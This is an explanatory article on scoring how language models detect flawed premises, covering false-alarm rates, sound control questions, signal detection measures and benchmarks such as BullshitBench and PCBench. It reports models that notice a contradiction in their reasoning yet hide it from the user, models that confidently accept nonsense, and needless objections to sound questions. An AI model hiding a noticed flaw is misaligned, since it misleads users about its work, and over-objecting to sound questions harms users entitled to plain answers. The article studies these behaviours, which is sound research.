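# False alarms and sound control questions in tests of whether language models notice flawed premises

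## False alarms, control questions and how they are counted

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get many *flawed questions*. A question is flawed if the person asking it believes something false, contradicts themselves, describes something impossible or leaves out a fact that the answer needs. Researchers study how models handle these questions with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. They usually score whether the model objects or answers as though nothing were wrong.

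A model that objected to every question would get full marks on a set of flawed questions, but nobody would want to use it. Evaluators can detect such a model by mixing in *sound questions*, which have no flawed premises, and counting how often the model objects to them. Each of these objections is a *false alarm*. Many evaluations skip this count, as Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) point out in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*.

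### A flawed question, its twin and four replies

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A library has 50 books. Half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish. How many are in Spanish? The answer is 20. Li and colleagues then made the question flawed by adding a sentence that puts the German share at 20%. This contradicts the earlier figure, so the answer could be 20 or 15. The original question is the *twin* of the flawed one, meaning a sound question that differs from it only in the detail that creates the flaw.

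A model can reply to either version in four ways.

| Reply | To the flawed question | To its sound twin |
|---|---|---|
| Premise correction | The German share cannot be both 10% and 20% | The percentages do not add up (in fact they do) |
| Caveated answer | The two German figures conflict; going by the later one, 15 | 20, although the percentages look doubtful |
| Refusal | No answer, with or without a reason | No answer, with or without a reason |
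| Unqualified answer | 20 | 20 |

Two of these rows are easy to score. A premise correction is right for the flawed question and a false alarm for the twin. An unqualified answer is a failure on the flawed question and the right reply to the twin, at least as far as objections go. (A model that told the twin's author "22 books" would be wrong, but it would not have raised a false alarm.)

Answers that come with a caveat are harder to score. Li and colleagues give one as their example of good behaviour, in which the model notices the conflict, takes the later figure and arrives at 15. Under their scoring rule, a reply passes if any part of it identifies a specific flaw and explains it clearly, whatever comes afterwards. A critic could object that a reader who skips to the last line will take 15 as the answer to a question that has none. The rule seems reasonable for a caveat this specific,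 and a vague remark about unusual figures would not pass.

If a caveat counts as an objection on flawed questions, it has to count as one on sound questions too. Otherwise a model that attached a doubt to every answer would get credit for detecting flaws without being penalized for its baseless doubts. Someone who scores the sound twin only by its final number would mark "20, although the percentages look doubtful" as correct and miss the false alarm.

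Tests can also differ in how they score refusals. "I can't answer that" names no flaw, so it fails the rule of Li and colleagues, but a test that scores whether the model withholds an answer would give it full credit. On the twin, it is a bad reply by any standard, but it may not be a false alarm in the narrow sense, since the model may have withheld the answer for a reason unrelated to the premises. A reply that points out the contradiction and then declines to give a number is both a premise correction and a refusal, so the grading rules have to specify how to count it. Forensic science has a similar problem when examiners call a comparison inconclusive. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, advise researchers to record such answers separately from the definite ones. Counting refusals separately would likewise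 let readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

Researchers usually sort free-text replies with a judge model, a language model that grades the replies of other models. Wang and colleagues had theirs grade on a scale from 1 to 5 rather than in categories. On flawed questions, a 1 means that the reply ignored or reinforced the false assumption, and a 5 means that it clearly identified the assumption and justified the correction. On sound questions, a 1 means that the reply wrongly attempted a correction, and a 5 means that it attempted none. A scale allows middle scores for replies that hedge, but its average is harder to interpret than a rate.

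### The two-by-two table

After the grader has marked every reply as an objection or no objection, four counts give the full result: flawed questions with and without an objection, and sound questions with and without one. For example, two invented models, A and B, each answer 1,000 questions, of which 100 are flawed. Model A objects to 90% of the flawed questions and 60% of the sound ones, while model B objects to 50% of the flawed questions and 10% of the sound ones.

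| | Model objects | Model does not object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flawed questions | Hits: A 90, B 50 | Misses: A 10, B 50 |
| 900 sound questions | False alarms: A 540, B 90 | Correct acceptances: A 360, B 810 |

The *detection rate*, H, also called recall or hit rate, is the share of flawed questions to which the model objects. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of sound questions to which it objects. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so adding questions of one kind does not change the rate for the other.

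*Precision* runs down the left-hand column. It is the share of the model's objections that hit a flawed question: 90 out of 630 for A, or about 14%, and 50 out of 140 for B, or about 36%. Precision does change with the mix of questions. The share of all questions that are flawed is the *base rate*, here 10%, and if π stands for it then

precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F].

At a base rate of 50%, which is common in benchmarks with paired questions, A's precision would be 60% and B's 83%, with no change in either model. The 60% figure alone would mislead a user facing a base rate of 10%, where six out of seven of A's objections are wrong. The base rate in real use looks closer to 10% than to 50%, since Wang and colleagues found that about 13% of a small sample of real chatbot questions were flawed.

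On flawed questions alone, A beats B by 90% to 50%. Tests of people can be just as misleading when they leave out half of the table. Robson and colleagues showed pairs of fingerprints to 44 professional examiners and 44 novices, who had to say whether both prints came from the same finger. The two groups were fairly close on the matching pairs, with the examiners recognising 77% and the novices 70%. On the pairs from different fingers, the novices declared a match 52% of the time and the examiners 12%. A test with only matching pairs would have missed most of the difference between trained examiners and untrained people.

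Merging both rows into one accuracy figure does not solve this, because accuracy also depends on the share of flawed questions. With 10% flawed questions, A is right on about 45% of the 1,000 questions and B on about 86%. A model that never objected to anything would score 90%, more than either. With 90% flawed questions, A scores 85% and B 54%. *GeoContext* (2026) and *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), two works on models that interpret images, face the same problem. In *GeoContext*, where models judge claims about a location, a model that rejected every claim would be right about all the false ones even if it knew nothing about the location. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, where models decide which damaged buildings deserve a red label, a model that assigns red labels more freely can raise both its recall and its accuracy on a benchmark with many red cases, even if its ability to tell the buildings apart stays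 the same or gets worse.

### Separating discrimination from threshold

Model A objects much more readily than model B and is somewhat worse at telling questions with flawed premises from sound ones. Signal detection theory measures each of these with a separate number.

Signal detection theory assumes that every question produces some suspicion in the model, and that the model objects whenever this suspicion passes a *threshold*. Flawed questions produce more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some sound questions look odd and some flaws are hard to notice. If the threshold is lowered, the model catches more flaws (hits) but also raises more false alarms, without getting better at telling flawed questions from sound ones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that hits can increase while false alarms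 decrease only if the two groups overlap less.

*Discrimination* is the distance between the two groups. Its usual measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and the usual measure of the threshold is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the model objects to both kinds of question equally often. A c of 0 means the threshold for objecting lies halfway between the two groups. A negative c means the model objects readily, and a positive c means it objects only on strong evidence.

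For model A, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03, and c is about −0.77. For model B, d′ is 0 + 1.28, or about 1.28, and c is about 0.64. So B is better at telling flawed questions from sound ones, and A catches more flawed questions because its threshold for objecting is lower. If B's threshold were lowered until it caught 90% of the flawed questions, as A does, it would object to 50% of the sound ones, compared with 60% for A. If A's threshold were raised until its false-alarm rate fell to B's 10%, it would catch only about 40% of the flawed questions, compared with 50% for B.

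A simpler measure, common in medical testing, is Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F). It runs from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one, and it gives A 0.30 and B 0.40. J has the advantage of not assuming bell curves, but Stanislaw and Todorov list H − F among the measures that still mix discrimination with threshold. For example, if the invented model A moved its threshold to the midpoint and kept its d′ of 1.03, its J would rise from 0.30 to 0.39, almost level with B's, although A would be no better at telling the questions apart.

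The advantage of d′ depends on suspicion following a bell curve in both groups, with both curves equally wide. If either assumption fails, d′ shifts with the threshold too. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal widths as particularly doubtful in some tasks, and suspicion probably varies more among flawed questions than among sound ones, because flaws run from blatant to barely noticeable. A single pair of rates is not enough to test the assumptions. Researchers need graded responses, such as ratings of how suspicious each question looks, which give a pair of rates for every possible cut-off. Plotting these pairs gives a curve of hits against false alarms, and the area under it measures discrimination whatever threshold the model uses. Where a study reports only whether models objected, a small difference in d′ between two models with very different thresholds is unreliable. The gap between A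 and B, 1.03 against 1.28, is about small enough to raise this concern.

The formula fails if a model catches every flawed question or never raises a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Psychologists have two standard corrections. The log-linear correction, which *Search efforts and face recognition* describes, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of questions of each kind, before the rates are calculated. It applies to every model, including those whose rates are not 0 or 1. The other correction changes only rates of 0, which become 1/(2N), and rates of 1, which become 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of questions used to calculate the rate.

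Either way, the number of questions limits how high d′ can go. With the 1/(2N) repair, a model that makes no errors gets a d′ of 3.92 on 20 flawed and 20 sound questions, and 5.61 on 200 of each. In *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant*, an experiment with human participants, the highest possible d′ was 3.18 in one condition and 1.93 in another because the number of trials differed. d′ values near the maximum are therefore not comparable between benchmarks of different sizes.

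The threshold measure, c, is even harder to compare across benchmarks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies both formulas to a related problem, whether a language model acts, for example by calling a software tool, when action is warranted. On one benchmark, two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had similar balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often when it should not have. c distinguishes the two models on that benchmark. Comparing Gemma's c there with its c on another benchmark would mean little, because zero is the midpoint between the two groups of examples in a particular benchmark. Subtler flaws or stranger-looking sound questions would move that midpoint and change c, even if the model stayed the same.

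The value of c does not always measure caution either. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions so that "no" meant acting, and found that in four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act came mostly from a bias toward the word "no". Tests of premises that ask "Does this question contain an error?" will probably have the same problem.

The separation still helps in interpreting instructions to be sceptical. Stanislaw and Todorov cite an analysis of jury decisions in which the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty from innocent defendants. A *check instruction*, a prompt that tells a model to look for errors or false assumptions in the question, could work similarly. Detection would rise, and researchers would need the false-alarm rate on sound questions to tell whether judgement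 had improved.

### Which sound questions to use

The false-alarm rate depends on which control question the researcher picks. The closest control is the minimally edited twin. Since the library question and its twin share the same topic, wording and arithmetic, a model that objects to one and accepts the other must have reacted to the added sentence. Dong and colleagues built their test set, FLIPACT, on this principle. They ask whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room, then ask the same about a dangerously wet one. Both questions require the same knowledge of humidifiers, and only the state of the room changes the answer.

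Such pairs can also uncover a difference that the replies hide. Suppose a model says yes to the humidifier in both rooms. It may have ignored the state of the room, or it may have registered the difference and be too eager to say yes. Dong and colleagues look at how strongly the model leans towards yes in each case. A model that ignores the room leans equally far both times, while one that is merely permissive still leans further towards yes for the dry room. They also trained a simple classifier on the words of the questions and found that it did no better than chance on situations with tools it had not met, which makes it unlikely that models can pass on surface cues. Few tests of flawed premises include a check of this kind, and it would be cheap to add. (It matters because editing leaves traces: a sentence dropped into a finished word problem may simply read oddly.)

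Twins also have weaknesses. Generated pairs can sound stilted. Syn-QA², one of the sets that Wang and colleagues used, was made by swapping the people or things in entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and few users write questions like the ones it contains. When the sound version is a published problem and the flawed version is new, the model's training data may also have included the sound one. The easiest problems in the benchmark of Li and colleagues come from GSM8K, a well-known 2021 collection of school mathematics problems. A low false-alarm rate on such twins could partly reflect familiarity with the sound versions.

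Unpaired sound questions from the same source avoid the stilted wording. (QA)² draws on real search-engine queries and CREPE on ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and both sets include questions with and without false assumptions. These controls are closer to what users ask in practice, so they give a better estimate of how often users would run into a needless objection. They make it harder to tell why a model objects, because the flawed questions may be longer or concern more obscure subjects, and a model could then separate the two groups partly by length or obscurity. It also takes more work to be sure that a real user's question is sound, since the label depends on an annotator finding nothing wrong with it.

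An easy question on an unrelated topic is the least demanding control. In one training set used by Wang and colleagues, for example, the flawed questions were about cancer and the sound ones came from ARC-DA, a general reasoning set, because the cancer set had no reference answers for its own sound questions. If this training mixture were used as a test, a model that objected to every question about cancer could get a perfect score. Unrelated controls can detect a model that objects to everything, and they show whether training has damaged ordinary answering. But they are almost no help with the hard cases, where a sound question resembles a flawed one.

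*GeoContext* places false claims at varying distances from the true location and measures how the false-alarm rate changes with distance. (A false alarm there means accepting a false claim, rather than rejecting a sound premise.) It reports the distance, in metres, below which a model cannot reliably tell true from false. Premises have no comparable measure of closeness, but the false-alarm rate still depends on the controls used. A rate of 5% on sound questions that closely match flawed ones is a much better result than 5% on unrelated trivia.

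### Faulty controls, scarce controls and rare errors

Suppose the library question had said 45 books instead of 50. Half of 45 is 22.5, but the number of books in English must be whole. A model that pointed this out would be right, but the test would record a false alarm. Such faulty controls hurt careful models most. If three in 100 supposedly sound questions contain an oversight, a model with perfect judgement gets a false-alarm rate of 3%, while a model that accepts every question gets 0%.

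Nusrat (2026) had the same problem in *MedPhysBench*, which used calculations instead of questions. Medical physicists calculate radiation doses and shielding and check one another's results. Nusrat gave 12 models a colleague's calculation to check, sometimes with the full worksheet and sometimes with only the result. Half of the calculations were meant to be correct, and half contained one planted error. After the runs, he read the professional report behind his shielding problems. He found that the problems departed from the report on one rule and left one factor unspecified, so some of his "correct" calculations were open to dispute.

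He went back to the false alarms and looked at the values the models had proposed instead. Seven of them, from four models, matched the result of using the open factor as the report's worked examples do, though only four of the seven concerned the angle to which those examples apply. The disputed rule made one further calculation wrong by the report's standard. Models flagged it in 6 of 24 checks but never gave the report's value, so they seem to have been right by luck. When they saw only the result, Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised 16 false alarms, GPT-6 Luna 18 and gpt-oss-120b 37, and every one came with a "corrected" value that was itself wrong. Reading the reason behind an objection is the only way to tell a false alarm from a faulty control.

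Another difficulty is that sound questions are scarce. A model that raises no false alarms on 10 sound questions could, by the usual 95% interval, still have a true rate as high as 31%. With 20 questions the upper limit is about 17%. GPT-6.1 Sol raised none on Nusrat's 150 correct worksheets, which gives an upper limit of 2.4%. Whether a rate of 2.4% is negligible depends on the base rate.

Errors that reach a clinical check are rare, so Nusrat calculated each model's precision on the assumption that 1% of the calculations are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, shown only the results, detected 99% of the planted errors and had a false-alarm rate of 4%. In 10,000 calculations with 100 errors, it would catch 99 errors and also flag 396 correct calculations, a precision of 20%. If 13% of the calculations were wrong, the same two rates would give a precision of about 79%. At the 1% error rate, Claude Sonnet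 5.5, with a false-alarm rate of 11%, has a precision of 9%, and the six weaker checkers have lower precision still. These figures assume that the measured rates carry over to clinical checks. They are probably too high, since most of the planted errors were large, with 85% moving the final result by at least 5%.

The comparison of the two formats also contains a clear example of a shifted threshold. Given the full worksheet, gpt-oss-20b, a small model, caught 82% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Given only the result, it caught 96%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 39%. Hiding the working would have looked like an improvement if judged by detection alone, but Youden's J fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and d′, calculated from Nusrat's counts, fell from about 2.5 to 2.0.

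GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on the correct worksheets, so its estimated precision is 100%. But if its true false-alarm rate were at the upper limit of 2.4%, and its detection rate at the lower limit of its own interval, its precision at a 1% base rate would be 28%. Raising that worst-case precision to 90% would take roughly 3,500 correct worksheets with no false alarms.

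## BullshitBench: scoring objections when every question is nonsense

BullshitBench has no sound questions. Peter Gostev built it to find out whether language models object to nonsense or go along with it. In a conference talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) said he had not known what to expect and was surprised how easily the models went along.

Arena, which employs Gostev and ranks chatbots by users' votes, describes two versions of BullshitBench. Version 1 had 55 questions on general subjects. Version 2 has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and uses 13 techniques to make them plausible. Each question uses real technical terms and looks like an ordinary question from a specialist.

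### Questions and grades

One of Gostev's questions is how to "attribute variance in deployment frequency to the indentation style" of a code base versus the average length of its variable names, after controlling for the age of the repository and the size of its files. In other words, does a software team release new versions more often because of how it indents its code or because of how long its variable names are?

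Three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade every reply, and the final score is the average of their marks. The first two examples in the table are replies to the indentation question. The third is a reply to another question, quoted in Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, a blog post that reanalyses the published replies.

| Grade | Marks | What the model does | Example |
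|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pushback | 2 | Calls the question incoherent and does not go along with it | "You can't meaningfully measure this" (Claude Sonnet) |
| Partial challenge | 1 | Points out problems but still works within the premise | Strictly speaking this makes little sense, but both features are "strong proxy variables" for engineering culture (Gemini) |
| Accepted nonsense | 0 | Treats the question as valid and answers confidently | "I love this metaphor! Let's calculate the architectural moment of inertia" |

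Gostev did not say how the judges had graded the Gemini reply, but it fits the definition of a partial challenge.

The indentation question is arguably less absurd than it looks, because a statistician could run the regression it describes. The result would be weak evidence about causes, but indentation style does depend on the programming language, and teams that use different languages may well release software at different rates. Gemini's remark about proxies therefore has some merit, although Gostev told his audience he hoped they disagreed with it. Control questions that are meant to be sound but contain a flaw penalize careful models. Similarly, a question that is meant to be nonsense but makes sense penalizes a model that answers it sensibly, but not one that objects to everything.

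### The published results

Arena ranks models by their share of clear pushbacks. Its undated ranking covers 88 configurations, each a combination of a model and a setting for how long the model reasons before replying. Gostev added GPT-5.5 chat on 7 May 2026, according to the changelog of *BullshitBench v2*, his public repository under the username petergpt.

| Model | Clear pushback, version 2 |
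|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 chat (added May 2026) | 34% |
| o3 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Newer models do not always score higher. Google's scores rose from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37%. Anthropic's improved most, from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models do not always score higher either. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, pushes back six times as often as DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion.

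### A responder that objects to everything

A responder that objects to every question would get full marks on BullshitBench, because every question is nonsense. Even a program that always printed "This question is incoherent, so I won't answer it" would fit Arena's definition of clear pushback. The judges might mark down a stock sentence, since their instructions mention challenging the specific incoherence, but a capable model could avoid this if given the prompt "The next question is nonsense. Explain why". If the benchmark included sound questions, the same model would object to all of those too, and its Youden's J would be 0.

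No popular chatbot is this extreme, because its users would soon notice. The realistic concern is a smaller difference in how readily models object. Suppose models X and Y both push back on 91% of the nonsense questions, but X objects to 2% of comparable sound questions and Y to 30%. BullshitBench would rank them equal, although X is clearly the better judge, with a d′ of 3.4 against Y's 1.9.

The most useful sound questions would be ones that a wary reader might mistake for nonsense. One could ask how quickly to lower the temperature when using simulated annealing to plan delivery routes. This sounds like a BullshitBench question because it applies a term from metallurgy to deliveries. But simulated annealing is an established method for finding good solutions to planning problems, and "temperature" is one of its settings. If a model objected to none of a hundred such questions, the usual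 95% interval for its false-alarm rate would have an upper limit of about 4%.

*Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, is better protected against indiscriminate objections because it includes a separate set of ordinary problems. Its flawed problems come from submissions rejected for logical flaws or missing assumptions. A model that called every problem ill-posed would do well on the flawed problems but fail all the ordinary ones.

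Even easy controls make a low score more informative. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a small language model that runs on users' own devices. The model abstained on only 34 of 110 questions with false premises (31%) and made up answers to the rest. It also wrongly refused one of 150 answerable questions. These two rates give a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about 1.5, which suggests that the model can tell the two kinds of question apart fairly well but has a very high threshold for objecting. The d′ is rough, since it depends on a single false alarm and the controls may have been much easier to recognise. The audit instead concludes that the model fails to recognise when it should not answer. A score of 31% on BullshitBench would leave both explanations open, because it has no answerable questions.

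The scores show how often each model clearly warns users who ask this kind of nonsensical question. Low scores are therefore easier to interpret than high ones. GPT-4o-mini almost never gives a clear warning, so even a very low false-alarm rate would not help a user who has asked it a nonsensical medical question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gives a clear warning, but its score does not show how many needless warnings users should expect.

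Arena concludes from Anthropic's results that nonsense detection "appears to be a trainable capability". Training could have made Claude better at recognising nonsense, more willing to object to anything odd, or both. Nusrat's medical physics results are some evidence that Claude does not object indiscriminately, since two later Claude models accepted most of the correct calculations. But checking a radiation dose is a different task from judging whether a legal concept exists, so these results do not show which explanation applies to BullshitBench.

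### How much a partial challenge counts

On version 2, GPT-5.5 chat gave 34 answers graded as clear pushback, 39 as partial challenges and 27 as accepted nonsense. Its detection rate is 34% if only clear pushback counts and 73% if partial challenges count too. On version 1, it had 8 clear pushbacks and 20 partial challenges out of 55, so its rate is 15% or 51%. In his talk, Gostev grouped partial challenges with accepted nonsense because the model goes along with the question in both cases. He also found some of the clear pushbacks shaky when he read them closely.

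Many partial challenges would probably pass under Li and colleagues' more generous rule. Because every BullshitBench question is nonsense, the benchmark cannot show whether GPT-5.5 chat also raises doubts about sound questions. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether 73% fairly describes the model's judgement.

The middle grade also depends on the judge. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, a longer companion to the blog post, covers 8,000 replies from 80 configurations. Gemini gave a partial challenge to only 5% of them, compared with 19% for GPT and 22% for Claude. As a result, the choice of rule changes which judge is strictest:

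| Judge | Clear pushback only | Clear pushback or partial challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 42% |

All three judges gave the same grade to about 70% of the replies. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.66 when the grades were treated as unrelated categories and 0.80 when their order counted. The higher figure suggests that many disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

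The Claude judge marked Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did, so the data did not support Ashita Orbis's suspicion that it favoured Claude's replies. The GPT judge marked OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other judges did on the two-point scale.

Experiments with people could show how a partial challenge affects its reader. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), participants see one of several kinds of reply to a false statement: praise or confirmation only, praise followed by indirect pushback, indirect pushback only, or outright refutation. The false statements are the same for every kind of reply, so the comparison isolates the wording. BullshitBench could score both kinds of indirect pushback as partial challenges, though a reader who has just been praised may be more likely to miss the correction.

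### Noticing nonsense and refusing to go along

When asked about the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this "is not a standard legal term, but we can define it". It then built a scoring system for the invented concept. All three judges gave the reply 0, the score for failing to notice any problem.

Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 replies graded as accepted nonsense for similar cases and found 194, or 6%, in which the model appeared to object to the premise and then answered anyway. This figure is tentative. Orbis, a blogger working alone, produced it in an afternoon with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, by searching for phrases such as "not a real concept" and "cannot be applied". No one read and labelled the replies by hand. The critique also gives 4.5% as the rate at which the same phrases occur in accepted nonsense, and does not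 explain the difference.

The true share could be higher or lower. All of the clear pushbacks presumably contain an objection in some form, but the phrases appear in only about a third of them. The search therefore probably misses objections in the other replies too. But a matching phrase may not be an objection to the question. For example, "That is not a standard term, but we can define it" is a reasonable reply to a sound question that contains a newly coined term. Running the same search on replies to sound questions would show how often it matches such remarks.

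A first count put the share at about 25%, but it included words such as "metaphor" and "analogy", which were about twice as common in responses that accepted the nonsense as in those that clearly pushed back. Ashita Orbis therefore treats 6% as the defensible figure.

Even if the 6% is right, it barely affects the ranking. Giving those replies one mark instead of none would raise Google's average by 0.050, DeepSeek's by 0.055 and Anthropic's by 0.012. Anthropic's average is 1.35 and Google's is 0.63, so the gap would stay almost as wide. Arena's ranking would not change, because it counts only clear pushbacks.

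There is a good case for grading only what the user sees. The judges are told to consider whether the user would "walk away still believing the nonsensical premise". By that standard, the fiduciary reply deserves its 0, since a company lawyer who trusted it would have a method for measuring something that does not exist. The risk is greater in medicine, where a patient could act on a treatment plan for an invented condition even if the first line called the term unusual. Ashita Orbis accepts this argument as far as safety is concerned.

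The objection is that the grade mixes noticing nonsense with refusing to answer it, while charts on the results site call the share of clear pushbacks a "detection rate". The difference matters to developers because better knowledge of the field may help a model that misses the nonsense, but will not much help one that recognises it and answers anyway. Gostev saw the second pattern in GPT-5.4's reasoning, the text it writes before replying. Quite often, the model questioned the premise in one line and then tried to solve the problem for about twenty paragraphs.

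Ashita Orbis proposes two separate marks, one for recognising the nonsense and one for telling the user clearly. *Soohak* avoids part of the problem by failing both replies that give a specific answer as though the question were well posed and replies that refuse without addressing the mathematics.

The same disagreement affects how to interpret the results on reasoning. Arena found that longer reasoning does not reliably improve detection and makes it worse in several model families. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of settings, each pair from the same model, and found that more reasoning raised the score in 8 and lowered it in 11. Gostev suspects that developers have trained models so heavily to solve problems that extra reasoning goes into building an answer.

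Ashita Orbis partly blames the grading, but this is a weak explanation. The judges have to consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, which could penalize longer replies, and reasoning lengthened replies from models other than Claude by 155 characters on average. Replies from most of these models average nearly 4,000 characters, so the increase is only about 4%. Changes in length also account for just 14% of the variation in how scores changed, and even that link could arise because a model that decides to answer has more to write.

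Ashita Orbis's main example for the grading explanation is also unconvincing. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro opened its reply to a legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity" and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent", used theories of persuasion and litigation psychology to answer it, and got 0. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second reply, but that reply would have led a user to believe that a nonsensical question was excellent.

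These results don't show that reasoning makes models worse at recognizing nonsense, because it may instead make them less willing to object to any question. In that case, they would also raise fewer false alarms on sound questions.

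## PCBench: flawed problems with and without an instruction to check

The Premise Critique Bench (PCBench), which Li and colleagues released in May 2025, measures how much more often models object when the user asks them to look for errors. Each model gets every flawed problem twice, once on its own and once with a check instruction that begins "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering". The library problem, with its two German percentages, is an example of the benchmark's simplest kind of flaw.

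### Four kinds of planted error

Li and colleagues started from sound mathematics problems and had GPT-4.1 plant errors in them, in four ways.

| Planted error | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradictory premise: a second, conflicting version of one premise | Timothy has three times as many pens as George. He also has twice as many pens as George. |
| Contradictory inference: a statement that conflicts with what the other premises imply | By the other premises, a girl's name has 7 letters. The problem adds that it has 5. |
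| Flawed solution: a half-finished solution with a wrong step, which the model has to complete | Tommy caught 3 more fish than Darren, but the user's working adds 5. |
| Distracting query: a full solution with a wrong step, and a question about a different step | The user takes 60% of a tree instead of 80%, then asks why the last step multiplies by the price. |

In the bottom two rows, the mathematics problem itself is sound. The false premise is the user's belief that their working is correct.

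Each of the four kinds of error appears at three levels of difficulty. The easy problems are from GSM8K, the medium ones from Chinese college entrance exams, and the hard ones from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. PCBench has 100 flawed problems for each combination of error and difficulty, or 1,200 in total.

To pass, a reply must contain what Li and colleagues call a *valid critique*, a clear account of a specific flaw. The judge model, o3-mini, is given the location of the planted error and checks whether the reply identifies it.

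Under PCBench's scoring, a reply fails if it corrects an error without mentioning it. In one problem, a salon takes 20% off a $75 bill, and the user's working gives the discount as $30. DeepSeek-V3 used the right figure, $15, and reached the correct total, but it failed because it never pointed out the error. This scoring makes sense if the user is a student who wants to learn from their mistakes, but a customer who only wants to know the price loses nothing by the omission.

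### Results with and without the instruction

Li and colleagues tested 15 models, all released by spring 2025. The models' average detection rate was 26% without the instruction to check and 66% with it. Every model improved, by between 26 and 70 percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Check instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
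| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| Mean of all 15 models | 25.6% | 66.3% |

The instruction also changes how the models rank by detection rate. With it, DeepSeek-V3 falls from first to eighth, and o4-mini rises from last to second.

Without the instruction to check, models did best on contradictory premises, where DeepSeek-V3 detected more than 55%, and worst on flawed solutions. Models also detected fewer flaws in harder problems. DeepSeek-V3's detection rate fell from about 48% on the easy problems to 29% on the hard ones, where it still had the best result.

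Some models notice a flaw without reporting it. In one problem, a girl uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, but the amount she uses is also given as 182 yards, which is half a skein. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly reconsidered the figures and wrote that they contradicted each other. It then ignored the quarter and gave the user a total of 364 yards without mentioning the contradiction. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards models more for completing the task than for criticising the question.

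The length of the replies suggests that such cases are common. On the easy problems, o3-mini wrote 3.9 times as much for the flawed versions as for the sound originals, although it reported only 14% of the flaws across the whole benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.7 times as much. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, wrote only 1.1 times as much. So many flaws that the reasoning models don't report still affect their replies. But the extra text doesn't prove that the models recognised the flaws, since replies also get longer when the arithmetic doesn't work out.

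With the check instruction, DeepSeek-R1's replies to flawed problems shrank from 2,590 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,014, close to the 956 it used for a sound problem. One explanation is that the instruction made it acceptable to report the conflict and stop.

### No count of false alarms

PCBench includes a sound original for each of its 1,200 flawed problems, so it had the controls needed to measure a false-alarm rate. But Li and colleagues gave models these originals only without the instruction to check, and used the replies only to compare lengths.

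| | No instruction | Check instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed problems | Scored for objections | Scored for objections |
| Sound originals | Run, but only the length counted | Not run |

The scoring rule could not have detected false alarms anyway. A valid critique has to identify a real flaw, and a sound problem has none, so a model that invented a contradiction in a sound problem would get the same mark as one that simply solved it. On the flawed problems, a reply that names the planted flaw loses no marks for inventing others.

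Li and colleagues conclude that many models can criticise premises but rarely do so unless asked. The results support part of this. The judge looks for the planted error, so a model that gave the same objection to every problem would fail. The models must have found most of the flaws to reach 66%. But a model can find real flaws and still invent others, as three models did in Nusrat's medical physics tests.

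The instruction could raise detection by lowering the model's threshold for objecting or by making it better at distinguishing flawed problems from sound ones, and PCBench's results can't show which. Suppose a model matches the average detection rates, 26% without the instruction and 66% with it, and wrongly objects to 1% of sound problems without it. If the instruction only lowers the threshold, d′ stays at 1.67 and the false-alarm rate rises to about 11%. If it instead improves discrimination and the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, d′ rises to 2.75.

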